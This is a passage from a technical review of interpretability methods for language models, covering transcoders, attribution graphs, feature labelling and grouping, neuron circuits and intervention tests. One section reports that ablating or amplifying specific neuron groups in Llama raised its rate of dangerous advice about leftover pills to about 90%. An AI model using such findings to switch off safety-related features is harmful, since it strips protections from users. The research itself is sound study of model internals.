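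Another variant, the incremental CLT, saves memory by using the same decoder matrix for all the features that write to a given layer, so the number of matrices grows linearly with depth. On GPT-2, incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs of the same size, and with a skip connection added, they performed nearly as well as ordinary CLTs.

### Choosing how sparse to make the dictionary

Researchers can make a graph smaller by training the transcoder to activate fewer features or by pruning more of them afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs at several levels of sparsity and pruned the resulting graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, combining the two methods produced the best graphs. They recommend training a transcoder with 5–10 times as many active features as the final graph should have. For a graph with about 20 features per token after pruning, that means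 a transcoder with 100 to 200 active features per token.

This makes sense because the penalty in training applies to all text and can remove a feature that matters only occasionally, while pruning selects features by their influence on one particular prediction. Too much pruning is also harmful, since deleted features count as error.

The choice of activation function has a fairly small effect. JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, gave the best CLTs but needed careful tuning, since bad settings can leave many "dead" features that never activate. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features, was nearly as good and is easier to start with because the researcher sets the sparsity directly. Shuffling the training text by token, a standard step that needs a lot of storage, made training more stable but had little effect on the final result.

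### When a better score does not give a better graph

Researchers normally train transcoders to minimise reconstruction error at each layer. Small errors in each layer can add up to a large error in the output, which is a problem for researchers who want graphs that explain the model's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a set of skip-transcoders for GPT-2 to reproduce the model's final predictions as well as its MLP outputs. They used KL divergence to measure how closely the predictions matched, with all the transcoders running together and no error terms.

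| Measure | Before | After | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Lower |
| Unexplained variance in MLP outputs | 0.226 | 0.23 | Lower |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 | Higher |

The fine-tuned transcoders imitated GPT-2's predictions much better, but error nodes had slightly more influence in their graphs. A lower KL divergence is therefore poor evidence of a better graph. KL divergence depends only on the final predictions, so if one transcoder makes a mistake and a later one learns to correct it, the divergence falls even though neither has become more accurate. The researchers had hoped that fine-tuning would preserve more of the relevant computation, and they dropped the idea when the replacement score fell by 0.018. Such a small drop in one experiment doesn't prove that this kind of training is harmful, and they suggest that a different balance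 between the two goals might have worked.

Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score directly while developing CLT-Forge, but training became unstable and noisy, so they went back to minimising reconstruction error. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These good scores show that the open software works, but they add little to the case for CLTs over PLTs, because Draye and colleagues did not train matching PLTs and used different prompts and settings from the August 2025 comparison.

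### Choosing which features to label

A large dictionary also takes a lot of work to interpret, because a language model usually has to label each feature and then test the label. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) reduces this work by selecting the features that matter for a task before labelling any of them.

Feature attribution patching (FAP) applies the idea of edge attribution patching to cross-layer transcoder features. It multiplies the change in a feature's activation between a clean and a corrupt prompt by the feature's decoder vectors, which gives the change in what the feature writes to each later layer. It then multiplies each of these changes by the gradient at that layer and adds up the results to score the feature. FAP keeps the K features with the largest scores on each prompt, counting a feature separately at each token position.

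A feature with a low score may still matter in combination with others. A second version, FAP-Synergy, therefore tests features near the cutoff in pairs with features already selected. If two features each restore 0.1 of the behaviour alone but 0.5 together, their synergy is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the borderline feature moves up the ranking.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task. The table gives the average KL divergence between Llama-3.2-1B and a replacement model that keeps only the selected CLT features, so lower is better.

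| How the features were chosen | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activations | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Patching features individually | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

Choosing the most active features works badly, so a feature that activates strongly on a prompt isn't necessarily important to the answer. Patching features individually works well at K = 50 but hardly improves at larger K. Chen and colleagues attribute this lack of improvement to the robustness of CLTs to changes in single features.

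Fifty features chosen with FAP-Synergy reportedly match 75 chosen by the baseline, which would cut labelling costs by 33%. The actual saving may differ, because these are limits per prompt, while labelling costs depend on how many different features appear across all the prompts. The advantage also disappears by 200 features per prompt, and the results vary a lot between prompts. Perhaps more importantly, even 200 features recovered on average only 43% of Llama's logit difference and 55% of Gemma-2-2B's.

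### Helices and lookup tables

Lindsey and colleagues make the more basic criticism that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model's activations. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for preserving the arrangement of related activations.

Their example is addition. Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. A helix combines a straight line, which grows with the number, with circles, on which the number goes round and round. A circle that repeats every 10 steps, for instance, encodes the last digit, with each step equal to 36 degrees. To find the last digit of 57 + 39, a model could add the angles for 7 and 9:

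252° + 324° = 576° = 360° + 216°

An angle of 216 degrees corresponds to 6, the last digit of 96. The same rule works for every pair of numbers.

Attribution graphs for addition show "lookup table" features rather than a helix or a rotation. Each feature is active for a particular combination of inputs, such as one number ending in 7 and the other in 9. A complete table for last digits would need 100 entries if the order of the two numbers matters, or 55 if it doesn't. The graph for any one sum shows only the few entries that apply to it.

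A lookup table and a smooth rotation can both give the right answer for every sum, so the outputs alone don't show which one the model uses. Training a sparse dictionary favours something like a table, because a narrow feature for each combination keeps few features active at once. The sparsity penalty discourages a smooth rotation, which involves the whole circle on every prompt. The lookup features may still accurately summarise what the MLP does for particular inputs, and researchers have altered the model's answers to "36 + 59" by changing such features. But finding them on a few prompts is weak evidence that the model stores addition as a table.

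Similar doubts arise from Goodfire's CLT trace of how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The trace contained many narrow features, including one that responds only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and that suppresses smaller numbers and promotes larger ones. Other features promote large numbers whatever the starting year, and one promotes even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with the task. This differs from the earlier hand-made circuit, and the Goodfire team thought the narrowness probably came from how sparse transcoders represent computation.

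To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with dedicated "-ent" features. Lindsey and colleagues also can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces.

### Circuits made of neurons

A model's own neurons avoid some of these problems because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers mostly gave up on them because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that circuit researchers had not tested neurons fairly.

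They used Llama 3.1 8B and a subject-verb agreement task, in which the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the units by attribution score on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. They also ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, which should destroy the behaviour.

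Two changes made neuron circuits competitive with circuits of SAE features. The first was to use the neurons themselves, which are the values just before an MLP layer's final matrix. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's outputs, a shorter list of values that comes after that matrix. By switching to neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units. A likely reason is that the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, before the final matrix mixes them together, which makes individual neurons more likely than individual outputs to have distinct roles.

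The other change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, which holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts fixed during the backward pass. RelP needs one backward pass where integrated gradients used 10. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost eliminated it. This total counts a neuron separately at each token position. The SAE circuits were about the same size.

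The connections between neurons are less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, too many for anyone to read.

They also traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The search returned 257 neurons, not counting 12 they had excluded by hand. They picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Anthropic found with a CLT in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, turning down just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

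This is good evidence that neurons can have clear roles in a circuit, but the result depends partly on selection. People chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons because their labels fitted the story, and some of those labels fit loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The main experiments compare neurons with SAE features rather than transcoder features, so a CLT might still give a smaller or clearer circuit on the same model. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new dictionary with neurons, which would help to test this.

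### The dispute over whether neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), arguing that researchers can study neurons directly instead of untangling them first. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

The best-known example of a mixed neuron came from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Many neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 looked incoherent, which Cammarata attributes to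 the model's architecture. When he retrained the model with modern architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer.

For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two "poles", its positive and negative activity, which can mean different things. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% remain unexplained.

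Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to words with "pr" and to strings of encoded text in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they also contained "pr" words. Someone who looked only at the raw passages could easily have concluded that the neuron was responding to unrelated things.

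In a footnote, Cammarata says that the percentage of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He advises readers to treat the figures as a rough guide.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. A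 neuron for pointed objects could play a different and dangerous role when active together with another neuron.

This objection matters particularly for circuits because a label usually describes a neuron's strongest activations, while a circuit may depend on many weak ones, where the label is least reliable. If 200 neurons each add a small amount to a prediction, the researcher needs to know what each neuron does at its activation strength on the prompt being studied.

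Other critics doubt how far the results go. *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals.

Some supporters compare the 90% figure with Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, which could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and the standards for calling a neuron interpretable are different. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. But both the tools and the criterion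 have changed since the 2023 project, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Goodfire has promised a companion paper with more detail, which will make the audit easier for others to check. The essay and the experiments by Arora and colleagues are good reasons to try neurons before training a dictionary, which takes a lot of compute, but they don't yet show that neurons can replace dictionaries.

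### Training models with sparse weights

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a typical neuron would still have thousands of connections. To reduce that number, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In a model with 2,000 residual-stream channels, a neuron would normally read from all of them, but if only one weight in 1,000 is kept, it reads from about two.

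They then gave the models simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and removed everything each task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Analysts could follow some of them connection by connection, without transcoders or error nodes.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Most of their results come from models they trained from scratch. A circuit in one of these models may suggest how a language model could do a task, but it doesn't show how Llama or Gemma does it. Early experiments on linking sparse models to existing dense ones may eventually help with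 this.

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues released a viewer on Neuronpedia for OpenAI's Python model, covering only the MLP layers. Selecting a neuron shows the residual-stream channels it reads from and writes to, and the other neurons connected to those channels. A neuron's positive and negative activations can each carry meaning, so the viewer labels them separately. For instance, one neuron is most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the built-in function "sorted". The announcement warns that the work has "not yet been fully validated" and advises caution before using it for research.

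Arnau Marin Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are studying individual weights of the same model in a project called Weightpedia. They set one weight to zero, measure the change in the model's predictions on many samples of code, and look for a pattern in the samples where the change is large. They aim to understand each weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters. So far, they have published initial visualisations and some case studies.

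## Reading and labelling a graph, and comparing graphs across prompts

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To turn it into an explanation, an analyst follows the strongest paths, works out what each feature responds to, and groups the features that play the same role. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that this takes an experienced analyst about two hours per prompt.

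Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the process with an invented organisation. They gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". "DAG" is a single token for this model, so one graph covers the whole answer.

### Working back from the output

The viewer shows features as circles, error nodes as diamonds, and tokens and logits as squares. The analyst works through it in six steps:

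1. Set the pruning level, normally starting at the default of 80%.
2. Click the output token to see which nodes have the strongest edges into it.
3. Click the strongest of these to see its own inputs, and continue back to the prompt.
4. At each feature, read the passages that activate it most and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then write a label.
5. Pin the important nodes by clicking them while holding Ctrl (Cmd on a Mac). The pinned nodes form a smaller graph, called a subgraph.
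6. Combine pinned nodes that play the same role into a supernode.

Neuronpedia's viewer also accepts graphs made with other software if they follow its file format (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*).

In the acronym graph, the main paths to "DAG" start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote the whole string "DAG". Each word also has a direct edge to the output that passes only through attention heads. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also raise the logit for "DAG".

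The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out. A word with no strong edges may therefore still matter to the answer.

Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Those differences are irrelevant here because only the initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The analyst can therefore treat them as one supernode. In general, the features in a supernode should promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction.

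To check this reading, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every feature in one supernode at a time. Consistent with the graph, suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA".

### How labels go wrong

The easiest features to label are early ones that respond to a particular word and late ones that promote a particular word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the analyst may also need to look at what they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

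Machine-written labels can be too generic. On Neuronpedia, an older labelling method described one Gemma-2-2B feature as "citation numbers". Lin found that the token after the feature's peak was always "8", so a better label was "say 8". The older method had mostly used the tokens where the feature was active, not those that came next. Lin's replacement method also gives the labelling model the next tokens and the tokens the feature promotes. It is designed to find short labels, so it may miss patterns that extend over a long passage. Features that matter to the explanation are worth checking by hand, by reading the passages and looking at what comes after each peak.

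The passages that activate a feature most strongly can also fail to show what it does at lower activations. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Someone who read only its top passages would probably have discarded it. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and trust a label based on the top passages when the feature is only weakly active on the prompt, which can happen with neurons too. To avoid both mistakes, the analyst can read passages from the whole range of activations, especially those near the feature's activation on the prompt. The analyst can then write a label from half of the passages and test it by predicting where the feature is active in the rest.

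Labels can be wrong even for simple tasks. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They thought it detected any sum ending in 5, because a 5 often followed in the text. They could correct the label by plotting the feature's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. More generally, a good test uses a case where two possible labels imply different activations. Here, 17 + 28 would work because the sum ends in 5 but the numbers being added don't end in 6 and 9.

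### How supernodes go wrong

Grouping leaves even more room for judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groups they needed, so they grouped nodes by hand and left readers to judge the results. They also didn't measure how much of the prediction their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" features. An analyst who expects a particular explanation can easily find a few features that fit each step and ignore the rest.

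One safeguard is to label the features before seeing the graph, from a shuffled list that includes features from unrelated prompts. A second person can then group the nodes without seeing the first person's groups. To compare the two groupings, count the pairs of nodes on which they agree. Suppose six nodes make 15 pairs, and the two analysts divide them like this:

| Analyst | "Digital" | "Say D" |
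|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, c | d, e, f |
| Second | a, b | c, d, e, f |

The two analysts both put four pairs together (ab, de, df and ef) and both keep six apart, so they agree on 10 of 15 pairs, or 67%. This figure needs a baseline because, with many small groups, most pairs are apart in any grouping, and even random groupings can agree on a high percentage of pairs. Shuffling one analyst's assignments shows how much agreement to expect by chance. The amount of influence in nodes that neither analyst grouped is also worth reporting.

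### Probe prompting

Probe prompting automates both labelling and grouping by testing each feature on a few related prompts. It first appeared in November 2025 in a post called *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. Birardi and Paulo's later paper tests it on Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes about four or five new prompts around them. The software records where each feature is most active in these prompts, then uses fixed rules to assign one of four roles:

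- A dictionary feature peaks on the same word each time, such as "Texas".
- A concept feature peaks on several related words.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the prompt.
- A "say X" feature is in the later half of the model and peaks on words such as "is" or "the" next to the word X.

Features with the same role and name become one supernode. The rules are explicit, so a researcher can check why a feature is in a particular group.

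Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppressed the features for one state's city, name and capital and amplified those for another state. They counted a swap as successful if the new capital appeared in the model's output. The table compares the results with those of swaps that used the same number of randomly chosen features in each layer.

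| Question | Pairs | Probe prompting | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's creator | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

On the capitals task, features chosen only for their high influence succeeded on 4.2% of pairs, so the grouping clearly helps. But the success rates are best-case figures. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo could choose the best of seven combinations of groups, and they searched for a better amplification strength if the default of 20 failed. They ran a similar search for the random features, but with only three sets to choose from.

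The results were closer in the comparison with human groups. With the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin as the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the other 49 states and the human groups for 38. The human groups supplied only the target features, because nobody had labelled the other 49 graphs by hand. Success doesn't mean that every label is right, since a large group can change the answer even if some of its features don't belong.

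The automatic subgraph also scored higher than the human one on completeness (0.83 against 0.70) and replacement (0.53 against 0.30). However, it contained 458 features, while the human one contained only 21. Both scores count influence that passes through grouped features, so adding features tends to raise them.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group features instead. GPT-5 mini groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and refines the result. Its instructions are to leave weak features ungrouped, keep features for X separate from those that promote or suppress X, and produce a cohesive graph in which each group feels connected to another. Cohesion makes the graph easier to read, but asking for it could encourage the model to invent a neat story, as a human analyst might.

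### ADAG

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (April 2026) group features by what activates them and how they affect the output. Their method works with several kinds of unit, though they tested it on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron and prompt, it calculates how much of the activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron adds to each likely output. The eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers, so looking only at nearby text would miss a lot.

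ADAG compares two neurons by their inputs (similarity a) and by their effects on the output (similarity b). It sets negative values to zero and combines the two:

similarity = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the result is 0.72. If a is still 0.9 but the neurons have opposite effects on the output, so that b is −0.8, the result is 0. A simple average would be 0.05, which might put the neurons in the same group. ADAG averages the similarities over prompts and groups the neurons using spectral clustering, a standard method for putting similar items together. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

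Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's clustering with k-means, a simpler clustering method, on questions about state capitals. With 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs that k-means grouped together had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 0.1% for ADAG. The k-means groups were also much less even in size. ADAG's groups still overlapped considerably, scoring 0.19 with 64 groups on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

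To label a group, one language model writes a description and another uses it to predict the group's inputs or effects. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On eight groups made by people, the descriptions had these average scores:

| What the label describes | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Effect on the output | 0.65 | 0.81 |

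The language model's advantage on outputs is hard to interpret because its score comes from the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same scoring system. A fairer test would use one set of prompts to choose the description and another to score it.

### One graph records one computation

Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of the steps a program took on one input. A graph for 57 + 39 can show how the model reached 96, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

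Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows this limit in the GPT-2 trace mentioned earlier, for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". According to the earlier manual analysis of this task, neurons work together to promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire selected the features with the strongest edges to the likely answers in its graph for 1711. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and measured how each feature affected every possible two-digit ending.

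| Feature | Starting years on which it acts | Effect on the ending |
|---|---|---|
| 349410 | Only 11 | Promotes numbers around 11 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | Promotes about 10 to 30 and suppresses higher numbers |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Promotes low numbers and suppresses high ones |
| 425104 | Little dependence on the year | Promotes numbers above 12, especially above 60 |

These features don't form a general rule for "greater than". One can promote 62 even when the war started in 1790, and another often promotes numbers that are too low. Goodfire suspects that other starting years activate other narrow features, so a graph for 1764 might look quite different. Using many prompts to select features might have produced a cleaner circuit, closer to the earlier account.

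The study also shows that top passages aren't enough to label a feature. Feature 349410 affects the answer only when the starting year is 11, but its top passages include many kinds of text with numbers below 30. The top passages for feature 425104 suggest that it promotes the largest year in a sequence, but its measured effect depends little on the starting year. Goodfire doesn't know why the two kinds of evidence conflict. It may be because its measurements treat each feature in isolation, whereas features interact in the model.

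### Matching features across prompts

Making graphs for several prompts and keeping only the features they share can miss a general circuit, because a transcoder may use different features for the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all 12. Larger dictionaries worsen the problem because they tended to have more specific features. An analyst can group the various "say during" features by hand, but then the comparison depends on those groups.

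The choice of target may matter too. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces concepts detected by linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. It reports that graphs for the same concept share a stable core of features across prompts. It also reports an overlap of about 0.9 from the middle layers onwards, but this is between graphs at neighbouring layers for the same prompt, not between graphs for different prompts.

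ADAG can compare prompts even when their graphs don't contain exactly the same features. Arora and colleagues used it on about 150 versions of a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give dangerous advice about leftover pills. They divided the neurons into 20 groups and changed each group's activations on the original prompt, where Llama normally gave harmful advice in 28% of replies. One group of 13 neurons responds to the word "pills" and normally steers the model towards safer advice. Setting this group to zero raised the rate of harmful advice to 88%. Doubling another group, which responds to "ridiculous" in the user's complaint about earlier advice, raised it to 90%. The two changes also increased incoherent replies from 5% to 21% and 13% respectively, so they weren't perfectly targeted.

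### Global weights and interference

Another way to study many prompts is to look directly at the connections between features. The part of each virtual weight that runs directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, so a researcher could in principle use these global weights to draw one circuit for all inputs.

Many of the largest weights are misleading. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Researchers call this interference. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the features most strongly connected to one that promotes names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

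They tried to correct for this by giving more weight to features that are active together:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average(source × target) ÷ average(target)

Here "source" and "target" are the two features' activations on the same token. For example, with invented activations on four tokens:

| Feature | Virtual weight to target | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
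| Target | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Source A | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Source B | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

For source A, the average product is (8 + 4) ÷ 4 = 3 and the target's average is 1, so the adjusted weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Source B has a virtual weight 10 times as large, but its adjusted weight is 0 because it is never active with the target.

With this correction, more of the game feature's connections made sense. However, the correction can make tiny virtual weights look important just because two features are often active together. It also handles suppression badly. If source B had a virtual weight of −5 and kept the target inactive on tokens 2 and 3, its adjusted weight would still be 0.

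Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they limited the analysis to a narrow task. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. For instance, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both fed into features for numbers ending in 5. The result is closer to a general account of addition than any single graph, but it describes the replacement model and leaves out connections that run through attention.

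### Recurring patterns in graphs

Researchers can also compare the shapes of graphs without considering what their features mean. Network-motif analysis counts small patterns of connections and checks whether they occur more often than in randomly rewired graphs. Michael J. Kenney applies it to attribution graphs in Circuit-Motifs, which Neuronpedia lists among its community projects. A common pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A affects both B and C, and B also affects C. The acronym graph contains one because "Digital" affects the output both directly and through features for the letter D. These loops are unsurprising in a model whose layers all add to the same residual stream, so researchers learn little about how the model does a particular task from finding many of them.

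### Predicting faulty reasoning from graphs

In October 2025, Meta researchers used graph measurements to predict when a model's reasoning is wrong. In the current version of *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026), they replace every MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a per-layer transcoder. They build a graph for each written step of a solution and measure properties such as the number of active features, how strong and influential they are, and how densely they connect. They then train a classifier on these measurements to predict whether the step is correct.

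They tested it on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A program checked the steps in the logic and arithmetic tasks. For GSM8K, a larger language model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of its judgements by hand.

The table gives AUROC scores, which measure how often the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The baselines use the model's output probabilities or its internal activations, and the first row gives the best baseline's score for each task.

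| Method or training task | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Trained on logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

The classifier beats the best baseline on every task it was trained on, but it transfers poorly to other tasks. After training on arithmetic, it does worse than the baseline on GSM8K, even though both involve calculation. Training on all three tasks works well for arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each.

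Even with the better scores, the classifier would raise many false alarms. In the logic task, only about 20 in 10,000 steps are wrong. To catch 95% of them, the classifier would also flag 79% of the correct steps, or about 7,900. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computing to be a practical checker and present it as a way to study errors.

The name "graph-based" also needs some qualification, because the graph's shape helps but much of the signal comes from how active and influential the features are. On arithmetic, removing the measurements of how the nodes connect lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measurements of the nodes' strength and influence lowered it to 88.3.

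In one case, Zhao and colleagues used the classifier to find and correct an error. Llama had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), but after finding that 5 + 9 = 14, it multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to find a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, Llama added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two examples show that the graphs can help locate the causes of errors, but not how often they do.

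## Testing a circuit hypothesis by changing features

An attribution graph describes the replacement model on one prompt, and the original model may reach the same answer in a different way. To test this, a researcher changes some of the graph's features, lets the original model finish its calculation, and checks whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. One successful change, such as correcting Llama's arithmetic by switching off a multiplication feature, shows that the feature can affect the answer. Testing a whole explanation requires predictions about several steps, including steps that should not change.

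### What changing a feature does to the model

The researcher picks a new activation for a feature, and the software adds the difference to the model:

added vector = (new activation − current activation) × decoder vector

Hanna and Ameisen add this vector to the output of the original MLP layer. Whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce therefore stays in place. The size of the change depends on the multiplier, as in this example with an invented activation of 5:

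| Intervention | New activation | Multiple of the decoder vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | −5 |
| Multiply by −1 | −5 | −10 |
| Multiply by −4 | −20 | −25 |
| Multiply by 5 | 25 | +20 |

Multiplying by −4 is five times as large a change as removing the feature.

In circuit-tracer, the user specifies each intervention by layer, token position, feature index and new activation value. The library returns the new logits and transcoder feature activations, so the user can check the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The URL of an annotated graph records its supernodes, so a script can read the features from the URL.

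The model a researcher changes affects what the test can show. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, used the same formula on Gemma-3-4B, but ran their tests on a version with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. That kind of test can show that a researcher misread the graph, but not that the original model uses a different mechanism, because the test doesn't use the original MLP layers.

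### Writing down the predictions first

A good test follows a fixed order:

1. Write the hypothesis as a chain, such as Dallas → Texas → Austin.
2. List the features and output tokens that should rise, those that should fall, and those that should stay about the same.
3. Choose the features, token positions, layers and strength.
4. Run the unmodified model and record everything on the list.
5. Run the intervention and record the same things.
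6. Repeat with control features that should not have the predicted effect.
7. Repeat on prompts that played no part in building the graph.

Predictions that some features will not change are easy to leave out, but they help distinguish one circuit from another. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball". In the graph, one path ran from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and another ran from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball. If these paths are parallel, suppressing either should lower the logit for "basketball" but leave the other path mostly intact, and the interventions confirmed this. If the "sport" features had depended on the "Michael Jordan" features, suppressing the "Michael Jordan" features would have weakened both.

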